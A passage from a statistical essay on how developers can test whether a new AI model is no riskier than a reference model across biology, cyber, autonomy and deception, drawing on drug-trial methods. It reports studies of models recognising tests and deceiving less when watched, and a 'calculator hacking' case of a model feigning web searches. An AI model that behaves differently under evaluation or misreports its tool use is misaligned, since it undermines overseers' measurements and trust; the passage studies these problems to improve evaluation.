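All these counts assume that the two models face separate, independent trials. If both models attempt the same tasks, the comparison usually becomes more precise, because a hard task tends to be hard for both and its difficulty cancels out of the difference. With equal hazard rates and a correlation r between the two models' outcomes on the same task, the variance of the difference is

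2p(1 − p)(1 − r) / n.

In cyber, two unrelated models with 30% hazard rates would disagree on 42% of tasks. If the candidate and the reference disagree on only 21%, then r is 0.5, and the number of tasks required drops by half to about 2,500. A candidate made by training the reference further may well agree with it more often than that. The analysis also has to use the paired formula, because calculating the standard error as if the two models had run separate tasks makes the interval too wide and needlessly fails acceptable models.

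Repeating tasks has the opposite effect if the developer wants to draw conclusions about tasks beyond the ones in the test. Say that each task gets m attempts, and write ρ for the correlation between a model's outcomes on two attempts at the same task. Then n trials are worth only

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 20 tasks, 50 attempts at each and a ρ of 0.2, the 1,000 trials are worth about 93. More attempts barely help, since even an unlimited number on those 20 tasks would be worth no more than 20 / 0.2 = 100. For the 4,930 cyber trials in the table, the developer would need nearly 1,000 different tasks. Pairing recovers some of this loss, but only the part that comes from tasks being hard or easy for both models alike.

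So the real constraint on joint power is often the number of distinct tasks, which somebody has to write. Computing time can't replace them.

### What a pass is worth

Low power is a problem for the developer, but it can also make a pass weaker evidence of safety, even though the cap on false passes still holds. Suppose 20% of candidates are unacceptable and 5% of those pass. If 15% of acceptable candidates pass, then out of 1,000 candidates, 120 acceptable and 10 unacceptable ones pass, so 7.7% of passes are false. If 80% of acceptable candidates pass, 10 of the 650 passes are false, or 1.5%.

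A pass multiplies a regulator's odds that the candidate is acceptable by the ratio of the two pass rates. That ratio is 3 at 15% power and 16 at 80% power.

The 7.7% figure is pessimistic because it assumes that unacceptable candidates pass 5% of the time, which happens only if they are nearly certain to pass in every other domain. A candidate that is exactly at the margin in cyber and identical to the reference elsewhere can also fail the weak tests in the other domains, so with 1,000 trials it passes only 1.7% of the time. If all unacceptable candidates were like that, fewer than 3% of passes would be false. False passes are most likely when developers have made their models much safer in most domains and worse in one.

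A fail from a weak test is even less informative. With the same 20% of candidates unacceptable, 22% of those that fail at 15% power are unacceptable, barely more than the regulator assumed before testing. At 80% power the share is 54%. I suspect that false fails matter more in practice than false passes, because a rule that keeps rejecting acceptable models will soon lose its authority.

### Drug trials and Spotify's guardrails

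Drug regulators accept the loss of power and ask for bigger trials. The EMEA requires significance on every co-primary endpoint at the full error rate, and tells sponsors to allow for the higher false-fail rate when choosing the trial's size. The FDA takes the same position and recommends about 90% power on each of two independent endpoints, which gives about 80% jointly. It advises sponsors to think carefully before using more than two.

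Offen and colleagues list many diseases with three or more endpoints, including migraine, osteoarthritis, acne and glaucoma. Vaccine trials often have ten or more measures of immune response. Their example closest to an AI safety comparison is a study of whether a drug disturbs the heart's rhythm. Under draft international guidelines from 2004, the drug had to be non-inferior to placebo at every time point the researchers measured.

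For migraine, the list has four endpoints: pain, nausea, sensitivity to light, and sensitivity to sound. The approach in the 2022 guidance has two: freedom from pain and freedom from whichever other symptom bothers the patient most. If the endpoints are independent and each has 80% power, going from four to two raises joint power from 41% to 64%. An AI developer can't drop biology or deception in the same way, but it may be able to merge evaluations within a domain.

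To plan for this problem, Schultzberg and colleagues at Spotify divide the tolerated false-fail rate by the number of tests that must all succeed. With four domains and a joint false-fail rate of 20%, each test is allowed a 5% false-fail rate, which means 95% power. The joint false-fail rate can't exceed the sum of the individual rates, so joint power is at least 80% however the tests are correlated. Cyber would need about 5,050 trials per model, only 2.5% more than if the tests were assumed independent.

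The simulations tested the rule in 100,000 experiments per setting, with five guardrails and an intended power of 80%. When the guardrails were independent and each test had 80% power, all five passed in only 33% of experiments. With the correction, all five passed in 87%. When the guardrails were almost perfectly correlated, all five passed in 77% of experiments without the correction and 97% with it, so the correction can give more power than intended. Spotify's full release rule also requires an improvement somewhere and no sign of deterioration or of a faulty experiment. In the independent case, experiments met this full rule 26% of the time without the correction and 86% with it.

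Schultzberg and colleagues also report that experimenters hesitate to make a measure a guardrail when it would need too large a sample. If the people deciding on the release look at that measure anyway, leaving it out of the rule only makes the risk harder to manage. A developer whose cyber tests are too expensive will likewise be tempted to leave them out of the rule.

### Recovering power without more trials

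Statisticians and drug companies have proposed several ways to pass more acceptable candidates without increasing the sample size. The table applies some of them to the worked example, with 1,000 trials per model in each domain. Joint power is for a candidate identical to the reference, and the last column gives the highest false-pass rate that any unacceptable candidate can reach.

| Rule | Joint power | Highest false-pass rate |
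|---|---|---|
| 5% error rate in every domain, 3-point margins | 15% | 5% |
| 5% in every domain, 6-point margins | 86% | 5%, for increases of 6 points or more |
| 10% in cyber and autonomy, 5% in biology and deception | 23% | 10% |
| 15% in every domain | 43% | 15% |
| 47% in every domain | 85% | 47% |

Doubling the margins has the same effect on power as running four times as many trials, and the 5% cap on false approvals still formally holds. But the claim is much weaker, since a model whose deception rate has risen from 5% to just under 11% now counts as acceptable. As a partial safeguard against overly generous margins, Spotify also tests whether each guardrail has deteriorated at all, and blocks the release if the deterioration is statistically significant. Such a test would stop the candidate in the earlier 4,000-trial example, which was significantly more deceptive than the reference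 but still within the margin. It would also stop some harmless candidates, so the developer has to allow for it when calculating power.

Letting the error rate vary with severity is more defensible. In the table's third row, a candidate that is unacceptable in biology or deception still passes at most 5% of the time, and the regulator has openly accepted 10% for the other two domains. Offen and colleagues suggest something similar for less important symptoms, where a drug would only have to show a "trend", for instance at an error rate of 5% instead of 2.5%. The gain here is modest, because the error rate for biology hasn't changed and its power is still only 51%.

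The 15% in the fourth row comes from controlling the average false-pass rate over several kinds of ineffective drug instead of the highest rate. Offen and colleagues propose this, drawing on work by Chuang-Stein and others. With two endpoints, they give equal weight to a drug that works on neither, one that works extremely well on only the first, and one that works extremely well on only the second. Keeping the average at 2.5% then allows each test a significance level of about 3.6% if the endpoints are uncorrelated. With four uncorrelated endpoints, each test can use a level of about 8%.

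Four risk domains have 15 patterns in which at least one domain is exactly at the margin and the rest are far inside it. If the false-pass rate only has to average 5% across those patterns, each test can use a 15% significance level. The candidate in the worked example, with its deception p-value of 0.075, would then pass. So would 15% of candidates that are at the margin in deception and far inside it elsewhere. The average is acceptable only if the 15 patterns are about equally common, and a developer's training choices affect which ones occur. Averaging over every possible ineffective drug would be worse, as Offen and colleagues acknowledge, because most of those drugs are so poor that they never pass, which brings the average close to zero.

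Niehaus, Viviano and Wüthrich (2022) go further in *Comment on “Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials”*, which told the FDA that two independent tests at 2.5% each approve a useless drug only 0.06% of the time, and that running each test at about 15.8% would raise this to the intended 2.5%. This is correct for a drug that has no effect on either endpoint. If the drug has no effect on one endpoint but works very well on the other, the rate of mistaken approval would be close to 15.8%. The same reasoning applied to four domains, with an overall rate of 5%, gives the 47% level for each test in the last row. At that level, a candidate passes if its measured increase is barely below the margin in each domain, so passing requires almost no evidence that the true increases are below the margin.

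FDA had already rejected a much smaller change, from 5% to 6% or 7%, saying it would undermine the evidence for each aspect of a disease that a drug must treat. Rejecting such a change also seems right for a safety rule meant to guarantee something about every domain.

Another proposal still caps the highest false-pass rate, but calculates it without drugs that seem unrealistic, such as one that does nothing for one symptom and works extremely well on another. Offen and colleagues concede that the benefit is inconsequential in trials with more than about 50 patients per group. The benefit is also small for AI models, even if we assume that no candidate is safer than the reference in any domain. With enough trials for 80% joint power, a candidate that is at the margin in deception and equal to the reference elsewhere still passes the other three tests 85% of the time, so each test could run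 at a little under 6% instead of 5%. The assumption is also poor, because developers work hard to make their models safer in particular domains.

They also consider a Bayesian rule, which starts from a prior view of the likely differences and accepts a drug if the data make it probable enough that the drug works on every endpoint. This rule gives a direct probability but no longer caps false passes, and it isn't necessarily more lenient. With a prior that favours no particular difference, the example's candidate has about an 89% probability of being within the margin in all four domains. If its deception p-value had been 0.025, that probability would have been about 94%. The candidate would then have passed the intersection-union test but missed a 95% threshold under the Bayesian rule, because the joint probability combines the uncertainty from every domain.

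A rule can gain power and keep the cap, but only if it isn't monotone. For example, with two independent domains, biology and deception, a rule could pass the candidate when both p-values are at or below 0.05, as usual, and also when both are between 0.05 and 0.10. If the candidate is exactly at the margin in deception, its deception p-value has a 5% chance of falling in each range. The candidate passes only if both p-values fall in the same range, so its chance of passing is still at most 5%.

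The new rule passes every model that the old one did, and some others. But it passes a model with p-values of 0.07 in both domains and fails one with 0.07 for deception and 0.01 for biology, so a worse biology result could turn a fail into a pass. Offen and colleagues describe a test by Snapinn and Sarkar for combination drugs that is also non-monotone and can accept a drug with p-values of 0.06 on both endpoints. For two domains with 80% power each, the extra passes raise joint power from 64.0% to 64.7%. The developer could get the same gain by running 1% to 2% more trials in each domain.

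## What counts as one endpoint

The intersection-union test limits false passes only for the quantities the developer tests. If the biology endpoint is the score on a multiple-choice exam, a pass shows that the candidate's exam score has not risen by the margin or more. The candidate might still give an amateur much more help in a laboratory, and the 5% cap on false passes doesn't cover that risk.

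The worked example used a single hazard rate for each domain. In practice, developers often run several evaluations in a domain and have to combine the results into one verdict. The rule they choose for combining them determines which candidates count as unacceptable.

### Three rules for the same biology results

Suppose the developer in the invented example replaces its single biology rate with three evaluations. The first is a knowledge test with questions about dangerous pathogens. The second is a troubleshooting test, which measures how often the model finds the fault in failed laboratory protocols. The third is a human uplift study, which measures how many novices with access to a model complete a harmless laboratory task that needs similar skills. The margin is 5 percentage points on each.

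| Evaluation | Sample per model | Reference | Candidate | Difference (points) | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 1,000 questions | 80% | 74% | −6.0 | −2.9 |
| Troubleshooting | 400 protocols | 40% | 46% | +6.0 | 11.7 |
| Human uplift | 100 people | 20% | 20% | 0.0 | 9.3 |

If each evaluation must pass, the candidate fails on troubleshooting. It also fails on human uplift, although the two groups of novices did equally well, because 100 people per model are too few. A model identical to the reference would pass the uplift study only about 22% of the time, and raising that to 80% would take about 790 people per model. Requiring every evaluation to pass therefore leads to more false fails, because each extra endpoint adds another chance of one and a study can fail the candidate just because it is too small.

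The rule can also miss a real increase in danger. Suppose that a novice has to complete both a knowledge step and a troubleshooting step, that each test score is the chance of completing that step, and that the two chances are independent. With the reference model, the chance of completing both is 0.80 × 0.40, or 32%. A candidate that scores 4.5 points higher on each test is within both margins, but the combined chance rises by more than 5 points, to 0.845 × 0.445, or nearly 38%.

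Under a second rule, the developer combines the three results into one domain endpoint. The plain average of the differences is zero and its upper bound is 3.8 points, so the candidate passes. But in the average, a fall in textbook knowledge offsets a rise in troubleshooting. If textbooks are easy to get and amateurs mostly fail because they can't work out what went wrong, the candidate is more dangerous even though the average difference is zero. Unequal weights could reflect this, but they may be hard to justify. Averaging across domains has the same problem on a larger scale.

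A third rule bases the verdict on the riskiest pathway, which could mean the evaluation with the largest increase or the one with the highest rate. If it means the largest increase, the rule is equivalent to the first one, because the largest of three increases is below a common margin exactly when all three are. If it means the highest rate, the verdict depends only on the knowledge evaluation, which has the highest rate for both models, and the candidate passes because its knowledge score fell. It would still pass if its troubleshooting score had risen to 70%.

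Using the highest of several rates as the endpoint makes sense only if the rates share a scale, such as the estimated chance of completing each route to a weapon. Even then, all the other routes can become as easy as the easiest one without changing the highest rate. This matters because attackers have different skills and equipment, so they won't all take the same route.

The uplift study is probably the best single endpoint of the three because it comes closest to measuring the harm itself, but it is also the most expensive. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025), an external study for the European Commission's research service, recommends a tiered approach in which developers run costly evaluations only on models that reach a capability threshold or are meant for high-risk uses. A developer could adapt this by running the uplift study only if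 the candidate fails a cheaper test. But if a good uplift result can overrule that failure, the candidate has two ways to pass, and the 5% cap no longer holds for the domain unless the developer designs the combined procedure to preserve it.

### A pooled pass with failures underneath

The choice between the first two rules matters in real data too. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested whether scaffolds change how safely models behave. A scaffold is software around a model that controls what it sees and what happens to its output. The study compared how six models behaved when answering directly and when running in each of three scaffolds. In ReAct, the model alternates between reasoning and using tools. In the multi-agent scaffold, a second copy of the model criticises the first's answer. In map-reduce, the model splits a question into parts, answers them separately and combines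 the results.

The study collected 60,112 scored responses on four benchmarks. BBQ measures social bias, TruthfulQA covers common misconceptions, and the third measures sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever the user believes. The fourth combines XSTest and OR-Bench, which check whether a model refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones. Gringras preregistered a margin of 2 percentage points as the smallest difference likely to matter to a deployment decision. The claim was equivalence, which is stricter than non-inferiority because the whole 90% interval must lie between −2 and +2.

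Across the pooled benchmarks, ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold each lowered the safety score by 0.8 points, and both were equivalent to direct use. Map-reduce lowered it by 7.3 points. The results for each benchmark are below with 90% intervals, and negative numbers mean less safe.

| Benchmark | ReAct | Multi-agent | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | −0.2 (−0.7 to 0.3) | −7.6 (−8.6 to −6.5) | −8.3 (−9.2 to −7.5) |
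| Sycophancy | 0.3 (−1.1 to 1.7) | 2.1 (0.9 to 3.3) | 0.2 (−1.5 to 2.1) |
| TruthfulQA | 0.6 (−0.1 to 1.3) | 4.1 (3.2 to 5.1) | −19.4 (−20.5 to −18.1) |
| XSTest/OR-Bench | −5.2 (−6.4 to −4.1) | −0.5 (−1.2 to 0.3) | 6.7 (5.0 to 8.4) |

Only four of the twelve comparisons showed equivalence: ReAct on BBQ, sycophancy and TruthfulQA, and the multi-agent scaffold on XSTest/OR-Bench. Eight met the easier standard of non-inferiority. But each scaffold failed on at least one benchmark, so none would pass an intersection-union test. Two of the three scaffolds passed on the pooled score. For the multi-agent scaffold, gains on TruthfulQA and sycophancy offset much of a loss of more than 7 points on BBQ.

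Averaging over the five models hid even larger changes. Under map-reduce, Claude Opus 4.6's rate of non-sycophantic answers fell by 16.8 points and Llama 4's rose by 18.8 points, but the average hardly changed.

Even a single benchmark can combine more than one endpoint. XSTest/OR-Bench has 375 prompts that a model should answer and 125 unsafe prompts that it should refuse, so a model can raise its score by refusing both kinds less often. The pooled score rose under map-reduce, but Llama 4's refusal rate on the unsafe prompts fell from 94.4% to 83.2%. A developer using this benchmark as a misuse endpoint should count only the unsafe prompts.

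Gringras also estimated the reliability of a composite of the four benchmarks using a generalizability coefficient, which is roughly the share of the variation in models' average scores that would persist with different benchmarks and scaffolds. The estimate was 0.251 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.879. This part of the analysis included only five models, and the interval is too wide to tell whether the composite is useless or very reliable. Gringras concludes that the data don't support basing a release decision on one composite number, but acknowledges that they don't prove such a number worthless.

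### Capability, propensity and safeguards

Some endpoints measure a model's capability (what it can do), and others measure its propensity (what it tends to do). Biology and cyber tests usually measure capability, while deception is mainly a matter of propensity. Vanschoren argues that high capability doesn't necessarily mean high risk, and that a model less capable than those at the frontier can still have dangerous tendencies. He says capability benchmarks are relatively mature, but safety benchmarks, which test directly for harmful behaviour, are still being developed.

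The two kinds of endpoint need different test conditions. For a capability, the evaluator wants the best performance the model can produce, because a determined attacker will look for it. For a propensity, the evaluator wants typical behaviour, so the endpoint is undefined until the evaluator specifies the situations to test. A model that deceives on 5% of prompts written to provoke lying might deceive on 0.01% of prompts in ordinary use. A candidate could be less deceptive than the reference on the provoking prompts but more deceptive in ordinary use.

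A developer also has to decide whether to test with safeguards, such as refusal training and filters that block dangerous answers. Suppose both models solve 2% of the troubleshooting problems with safeguards, but without them the reference solves 40% and the candidate solves 60%. The candidate is no riskier while the safeguards work, but it is considerably riskier if someone steals the model or gets around the filters. Testing with safeguards measures the risk from the product as released, and testing without them measures the risk if the safeguards fail.

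A developer that wants to claim both should include both as endpoints and require both to pass. The worst option is to compare a reference model without safeguards to a candidate with them, since the candidate could then pass because of a filter that would have worked just as well on the reference model.

### Tests that cannot show a difference

Suppose the reference answers 98% of the knowledge questions correctly and the margin is 3 points. No candidate can score above 100%, so none can exceed the reference by 3 points. The null hypothesis therefore cannot be true, and every model is non-inferior on this test. A developer could truthfully report a pass, but the result would give no information about the candidate.

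A test that is too hard can also hide a difference between the models. If neither model can solve any of the tasks, the measured difference is zero, even if the candidate has improved a lot at the easier steps that lead up to them. Running 3,000 trials instead of 30 adds little information when the tasks are impossible for both models.

This is separate from the problem of small samples, though a score of zero can involve both. In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi treat the claim that a model lacks a capability as a one-sided test of whether its success rate is below some threshold p₀. With no successes in n independent trials, the claim holds at the 5% level only if (1 − p₀)ⁿ is at most 0.05. That takes 299 trials for a threshold of 1% and nearly 3,000 for 0.1%. They applied their methods to published evaluations and found that several widely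 cited negative findings had too little statistical power for the policy claims attached to them. They also propose checking the evidence as the trials come in, which can reduce the average number of trials by up to 40% when the capability is absent.

A test that is too easy or too hard lacks assay sensitivity. ICH, the international body that aligns drug regulators' guidelines, warns in its E10 guideline on choosing control groups that this problem limits the usefulness of non-inferiority trials in many circumstances. Rho, a company that runs clinical trials, says to check that historical evidence shows such trials detect the drug's effect, that the new trial resembles the earlier ones, and that it has no defects that shrink the difference between treatments. An AI developer could check whether the test has separated models known to differ, whether the tasks and tools are still the same,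 and whether the grading is accurate.

Inaccurate grading can do more damage than one might expect. If the grader catches a share s of hazardous outcomes and wrongly flags a share f of harmless ones, then

measured difference = (s − f) × true difference.

Suppose a grader catches 70% of deceptive answers and wrongly flags 10% of honest ones. If the candidate's true deception rate is 8% and the reference's is 5%, the candidate is exactly at the 3-point margin, but the expected measured difference is only 1.8 points. With 1,000 trials per model, the candidate passes about 19% of the time instead of the intended 5%. This rises to 46% with 4,000 trials and 93% with 16,000, because more trials give a more precise estimate of the 1.8-point measured difference, not the true 3-point difference.

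In the human uplift study, a third group of novices working without any model would serve the same purpose as a placebo arm. This group's result cancels out when the developer subtracts one model's uplift from the other's. But if neither model's users did better than this group, the study may be unable to detect help from a model.

### Weak elicitation and recognised tests

A sensitive test can still favour the candidate if the reference has had more elicitation. Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability, for example with better prompts, more attempts or suitable tools. Suppose engineers have spent months tuning the prompts for the reference, which solves 40% of the troubleshooting problems. The candidate could solve 50% after similar work, but it solves only 38% with the old prompts. The measured difference is then −2 points, although the true difference is +10.

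Using identical prompts for both models can cause this bias, because the prompts suit the model that engineers developed them for. For a capability endpoint, it makes more sense to give each model the same elicitation effort and compare their best results. For a propensity endpoint, the developer should normally keep the prompts identical, since a prompt tuned to bring out deception in one model changes the situation the test is meant to represent.

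A model that recognises a test may also behave better than it would in real use. Suppose neither model deceives when it recognises a test, but otherwise the reference deceives 5% of the time and the candidate 15%. If the reference recognises 20% of the deception tests and the candidate recognises 80%, their measured deception rates are 4% and 3%. The candidate therefore appears less deceptive than the reference, although it deceives three times as often when it doesn't recognise a test.

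In the July 2026 OpenAI study *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues measured how recognisable tests are. They showed records of GPT-5.2's behaviour to a second copy of the model and asked it whether each came from a test or from real use. It classified 98.9% to 100% of the records from conventional evaluations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. The format, such as an exam-style question, often made a test recognisable.

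A model that can recognise a test when asked may not reason about it unprompted. GPT-5.2 explicitly reasoned that it was in a test in 1.2% to 26.8% of samples from two groups of alignment evaluations, which look for behaviour such as scheming, and in 0.018% of real conversations. These results come from one model, so they don't show how much recognition differs between a candidate and its reference. That difference would bias a comparison of the two, and a developer could measure it with little extra work.

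### Forecasting behaviour after release

The OpenAI study's main purpose was to replace tests that a model could recognise as tests with something closer to real use. The researchers took conversations users had with an earlier model, removed identifying details, and cut each conversation off after a user's message. The new model wrote the next reply, and an automated grader checked it for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from hateful content to lying about tool use. After release, the researchers graded real conversations with the new model in the same way. The analysis used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series.

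The comparison was with OpenAI's "challenging prompts", conversations selected because earlier models had misbehaved in them. A developer would naturally use this kind of evaluation as an endpoint. In the categories that both methods covered, a misbehaviour rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 after release in 13 cases. The simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of them (92%), and the challenging prompts did so in 7 (54%).

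Three of the challenging prompts' six misses were in the extremism category, where the test had a floor effect because every model scored 0.0% unsafe. Meanwhile, the unsafe rate in real use rose 17.9-fold, fell by a factor of 2.5 and then rose 5.6-fold. These rates never exceeded 5 per 100,000 replies, so the ratios probably depend on a few cases. But a comparison based on this test would have shown no difference at any of the three releases.

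The simulation also made a serious error in forecasting "calculator hacking", OpenAI's name for a model using its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. GPT-5.2 did this in 11.0 of every 100,000 replies. The simulation predicted a rate of 1.7 for GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. A developer relying on the forecast would have expected a large improvement, but the rate more than tripled. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI attribute the error mainly to differences between the simulated and real environments. They estimate that without those differences, the largest error in any category would have been about 2.5-fold.

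The simulation also did not beat a simple baseline forecast that every rate would stay the same as with the previous model. For GPT-5.4, it was more accurate than this baseline in 11 of 20 categories, but its average error across all 20 was no lower (p = 0.66). It was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in 3 of the other 9.

That baseline is of limited use for a release decision because forecasting the previous rate amounts to assuming that the new model is no riskier, which is what the developer has to prove. It works well when most rates hardly change, but it can never predict a change. Still, the result is a reason not to treat a simulated rate as precise enough for a narrow margin.

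The researchers committed to their GPT-5.4 forecasts before looking at the outcomes, but after the model's release and an improvement to the method. The forecasts for earlier models were retrospective. The study also excluded business customers, API use and conversations with attached files. A simulation of a million ordinary conversations will probably miss a failure that happens once in ten million. Such a simulation suits common propensities far better than rare catastrophic misuse, for which developers still need tests that target the worst case.

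### Scoring both models with the same instrument

A change in how a risk is measured can look like a change in the model. Gringras gave five models the same questions in multiple-choice and open-ended form. On 70 sycophancy questions, GPT-5.2 gave non-sycophantic answers 57.1% of the time in multiple-choice form and 60.0% in open-ended form. For Opus 4.6, the figures were 42.1% and 75.0%. Opus was therefore 15 points worse than GPT-5.2 in multiple-choice form but 15 points better in open-ended form. The multiple-choice answers were scored by automatically extracting a letter, while another model judged the open-ended ones, so the study can't separate the effects of format and scoring on this reversal.

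A scaffold can unintentionally change the instrument. Map-reduce usually dropped the answer options when it split a multiple-choice question across separate model calls. When Gringras put the options back, four of five models recovered between 40% and 91% of what they had lost on BBQ and TruthfulQA, so part of the apparent loss of safety came from the missing options. In another case, a scoring program counted the pronoun "I" at the start of long answers as a choice of option I, which created most of a 48-point gap between two commercial scaffolds.

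An upgrade of the judge, the language model that grades the answers, is the easiest change to overlook. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared older and newer versions of the same judges on an unchanged set of machine-learning research proposals. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about 0.3 standard deviations. GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4 by 0.45 standard deviations on a small set of proposals and by 0.73 on a larger one. Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals in the main pool the same score, although it wrote a specific and sensible comment on each.

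The sizes of these effects may not carry over from research proposals to safety transcripts, since Mistral's collapse did not recur when the same judge reviewed computer code. Suppose that in a safety comparison, the old judge caught every deceptive answer and the new one misses a third of them. The developer compares the candidate's score from the new judge with the reference's published 5% from the old judge. A candidate with a true deception rate of 8% would then score about 5.3%, and with 1,000 trials per model it would pass about 85% of the time.

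Zhang and Yang suggest checking a new judge on about 50 examples of known quality before relying on it. If it is only uniformly stricter or more lenient than the old judge, the developer can convert the old scores. If it ranks the examples differently, no conversion will work and the developer has to rescore the old answers. If it gives nearly everything the same score, the developer shouldn't use it. Zhang and Yang chose the cut-offs between these cases after seeing some of their data, and have tested them on only two further pairs of judges.

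Rescoring is usually the simplest way to compare two models if the developer has kept the reference model's answers, because the developer doesn't have to run the reference again. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI recomputed GPT-5's results on the challenging prompts for this reason after the graders had changed. Using the same judge for both models removes the bias caused by upgrading the judge, but if that judge gives almost every answer the same score, almost every candidate will still pass.

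## Adding the domains into a single score

A developer whose candidate fails in one domain may propose a different test, which combines the domains before reaching a verdict. The simplest combination is a composite score, a weighted sum of the changes in the endpoints:

D = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + wₖdₖ

The weights w add up to 1, and the candidate passes if the upper bound on D is below a margin.

With equal weights, the candidate in the worked example scores about −0.4 points. The standard error is 0.80 points, so the upper bound is about +0.9, below a 3-point margin. The p-value is about 0.00001, compared with 0.075 under the intersection-union test. Deception still rose from 5.0% to 6.5%, a 30% relative increase, but the falls in biology and cyber outweigh it.

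Averaging also requires far fewer trials, because chance errors in different domains partly cancel out. With 1,000 trials per domain, a model identical to the reference passes a test of the average score about 98% of the time, but passes the intersection-union test only 15% of the time. For 80% power, the developer would need about 440 trials per domain with averaging, or roughly 1,750 in total, compared with 11,900 for the intersection-union test.

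However, a 3-point margin on the average is much looser than a 3-point margin in every domain, because the four changes can add up to almost 12 points in any combination. If deception rose from 5% to 15% while biology and cyber each fell by 5 points, the average wouldn't change and the candidate would pass about 98% of the time. Tightening the margin only partly helps, because a large enough improvement elsewhere can cancel any increase in deception.

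Whether the composite rises or falls depends on the weights. Suppose deception gets weight w and the other three domains share the rest equally. The average change in those three is −1 point, so D = 1.5w − (1 − w) = 2.5w − 1. The composite falls if deception has less than 40% of the weight and rises if it has more. With a 3-point margin, the candidate would pass at any deception weight up to about 95%.

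Some composites have weights that nobody chose. Pooling all the trials, for example, weights each domain by its number of trials. The pooled reference has 650 hazardous outcomes in 4,000 trials and the candidate has 635, and the domains are weighted equally only because each has 1,000 trials. Under the 11,900-trial plan, cyber would have 4,930 trials and deception 1,110, so cyber would get 41% of the weight and deception 9%. Those trial counts reflect how noisy each measurement is, not how much harm each domain can cause.

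### Global tests and three-of-four rules

Drug trials often combine several events into one endpoint. Tamhane and Dmitrienko (2010), in *Analysis of Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, describe the LIFE trial of losartan, a blood-pressure drug. A patient reached the endpoint after a cardiovascular death, a heart attack or a stroke. The drug's overall benefit came mainly from its effect on strokes.

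A global test combines test statistics instead of events. *Procedures for comparing samples with multiple endpoints* (1984), by the statistician O'Brien, compared several. In the simplest, the researcher divides the difference on each endpoint by its standard error, adds up the results, and divides the sum by a number that allows for the correlations. Tamhane and Dmitrienko apply this to an arthritis trial with a statistic of 1.67 for pain, 2.18 for physical function and a correlation of 0.36:

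(1.67 + 2.18) / √(1 + 1 + 2 × 0.36) ≈ 2.33

The one-sided p-value is 0.011, so the trial succeeds at the 2.5% level. But the p-value for pain alone is 0.049, so the trial hasn't shown that the treatment relieves pain.

The null hypothesis in these tests is that the treatments don't differ on any endpoint. The alternative is that one treatment is better on at least one endpoint and worse on none. A candidate that is better in biology and worse in deception fits neither hypothesis. This gap matters because some global tests can find a treatment effective even when it did worse on every endpoint. One of O'Brien's tests can also do this, for another reason. It gives less weight to endpoints that are highly correlated with the others, and a weight can become negative. Tamhane and Dmitrienko recommend the simple sum.

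A k-of-K rule passes a candidate that is non-inferior in at least k of the K domains, instead of adding up the changes in risk. The candidate in the worked example passes a three-of-four rule because it is non-inferior in biology, cyber and autonomy. A candidate with a deception rate of 25%, five times the reference's, could also pass if its rate fell from 20% to 12% in biology, from 30% to 20% in cyber and from 10% to 4% in autonomy. With 1,000 trials per domain, it would almost always pass those three tests, and therefore the rule.

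The model would also pass on the average, which fell by 1 point. If deception kept rising, the model would eventually fail on the composite, but it would pass the three-of-four rule even if it deceived in every trial.

The rule also needs a correction for multiple testing. Three passes out of four support the claim that at least three domains are acceptable, so the null hypothesis is that at least two are not. Suppose two domains are exactly at the margin and the other two are certain to pass. The candidate then needs only one lucky result from the two bad domains, which can happen up to 10% of the time if each test runs at 5%. To cap false passes at α, a k-of-K rule can run each test at

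α / (K − k + 1).

This correction gives the full α for the intersection-union test, where k = K, and Bonferroni's α/K for the one-success rule, where k = 1. Under a three-of-four rule, each test uses a 2.5% significance level, and the candidate in the worked example still passes, with cyber barely below the threshold. The correction controls the error rate only for the claim that at least three domains are acceptable, so the fourth can be arbitrarily bad.

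### The case for judging the total

The argument for aggregation is that someone choosing between two models should prefer the one with less total expected harm, whatever kind of harm it is. The intersection-union test doesn't measure total harm, so it can accept a candidate that is 2 points riskier in all four domains and reject one that is 4 points riskier in one domain and 10 points safer in the other three.

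The next premise is that the domains can be compared. Governments already put deaths, injuries and financial losses on one scale when they decide which roads to repair or which medicines to buy. Even a strict rule requires comparing AI harms, because setting its margins involves a comparison. If the margin is 3 points in both biology and deception, a 3-point rise is equally disqualifying in each.

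The weights must also have at least a rough justification. Experts could estimate how often a hazardous outcome in a test would lead to real harm and how severe that harm would be. Their estimates would be uncertain, but a developer could publish them and let others try different values.

Finally, a strict rule may block a large gain in safety because of a small loss. Suppose the reference model causes 100 units of expected harm a year: 60 through biology, 30 through cyber, and 5 each through autonomy and deception. A candidate halves the harm through biology and cyber but doubles the harm through deception, for a total of 60 units. If the increase in deception exceeds the margin, the strict rule keeps the more harmful model in service.

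French transport law has a standard that seems to permit such trade-offs. Engineers call it GAMAB, for *globalement au moins aussi bon* ("globally at least as good"), or GAME, with *équivalent* replacing *aussi bon*. The state's technical service for ski lifts and guided transport (STRMTG) cites a 2017 decree as a legal basis in its guide *Principe GAME (Globalement au moins équivalent)* (2022). An earlier STRMTG guide traces the duty for urban systems such as trams and metros to a 2003 decree.

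The European method for assessing significant changes to railways, which dates from 2009, also allows GAMAB. According to Global Railway Review, assessors can apply codes of practice or use GAMAB to compare the new system with an equivalent existing one. If neither is possible, they have to estimate the risk explicitly.

If the comparison covers whole systems, a new tram line could have more of one kind of accident as long as it had fewer of another. Engineers can weigh collisions, fires and falls from platforms against each other because all of them kill or injure people, so they can be counted in the same unit, and because there are long accident records. AI developers have no such common unit for the risks in different domains, and no long accident records.

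Defenders of the strict rule can reasonably reply to the example with 100 units that rejecting the model only causes a delay. The developer can keep the improvements in biology and cyber, fix the deception and submit the model again. This reply assumes that the developer can fix one domain without undoing the gains in another.

### When fixing one risk worsens another

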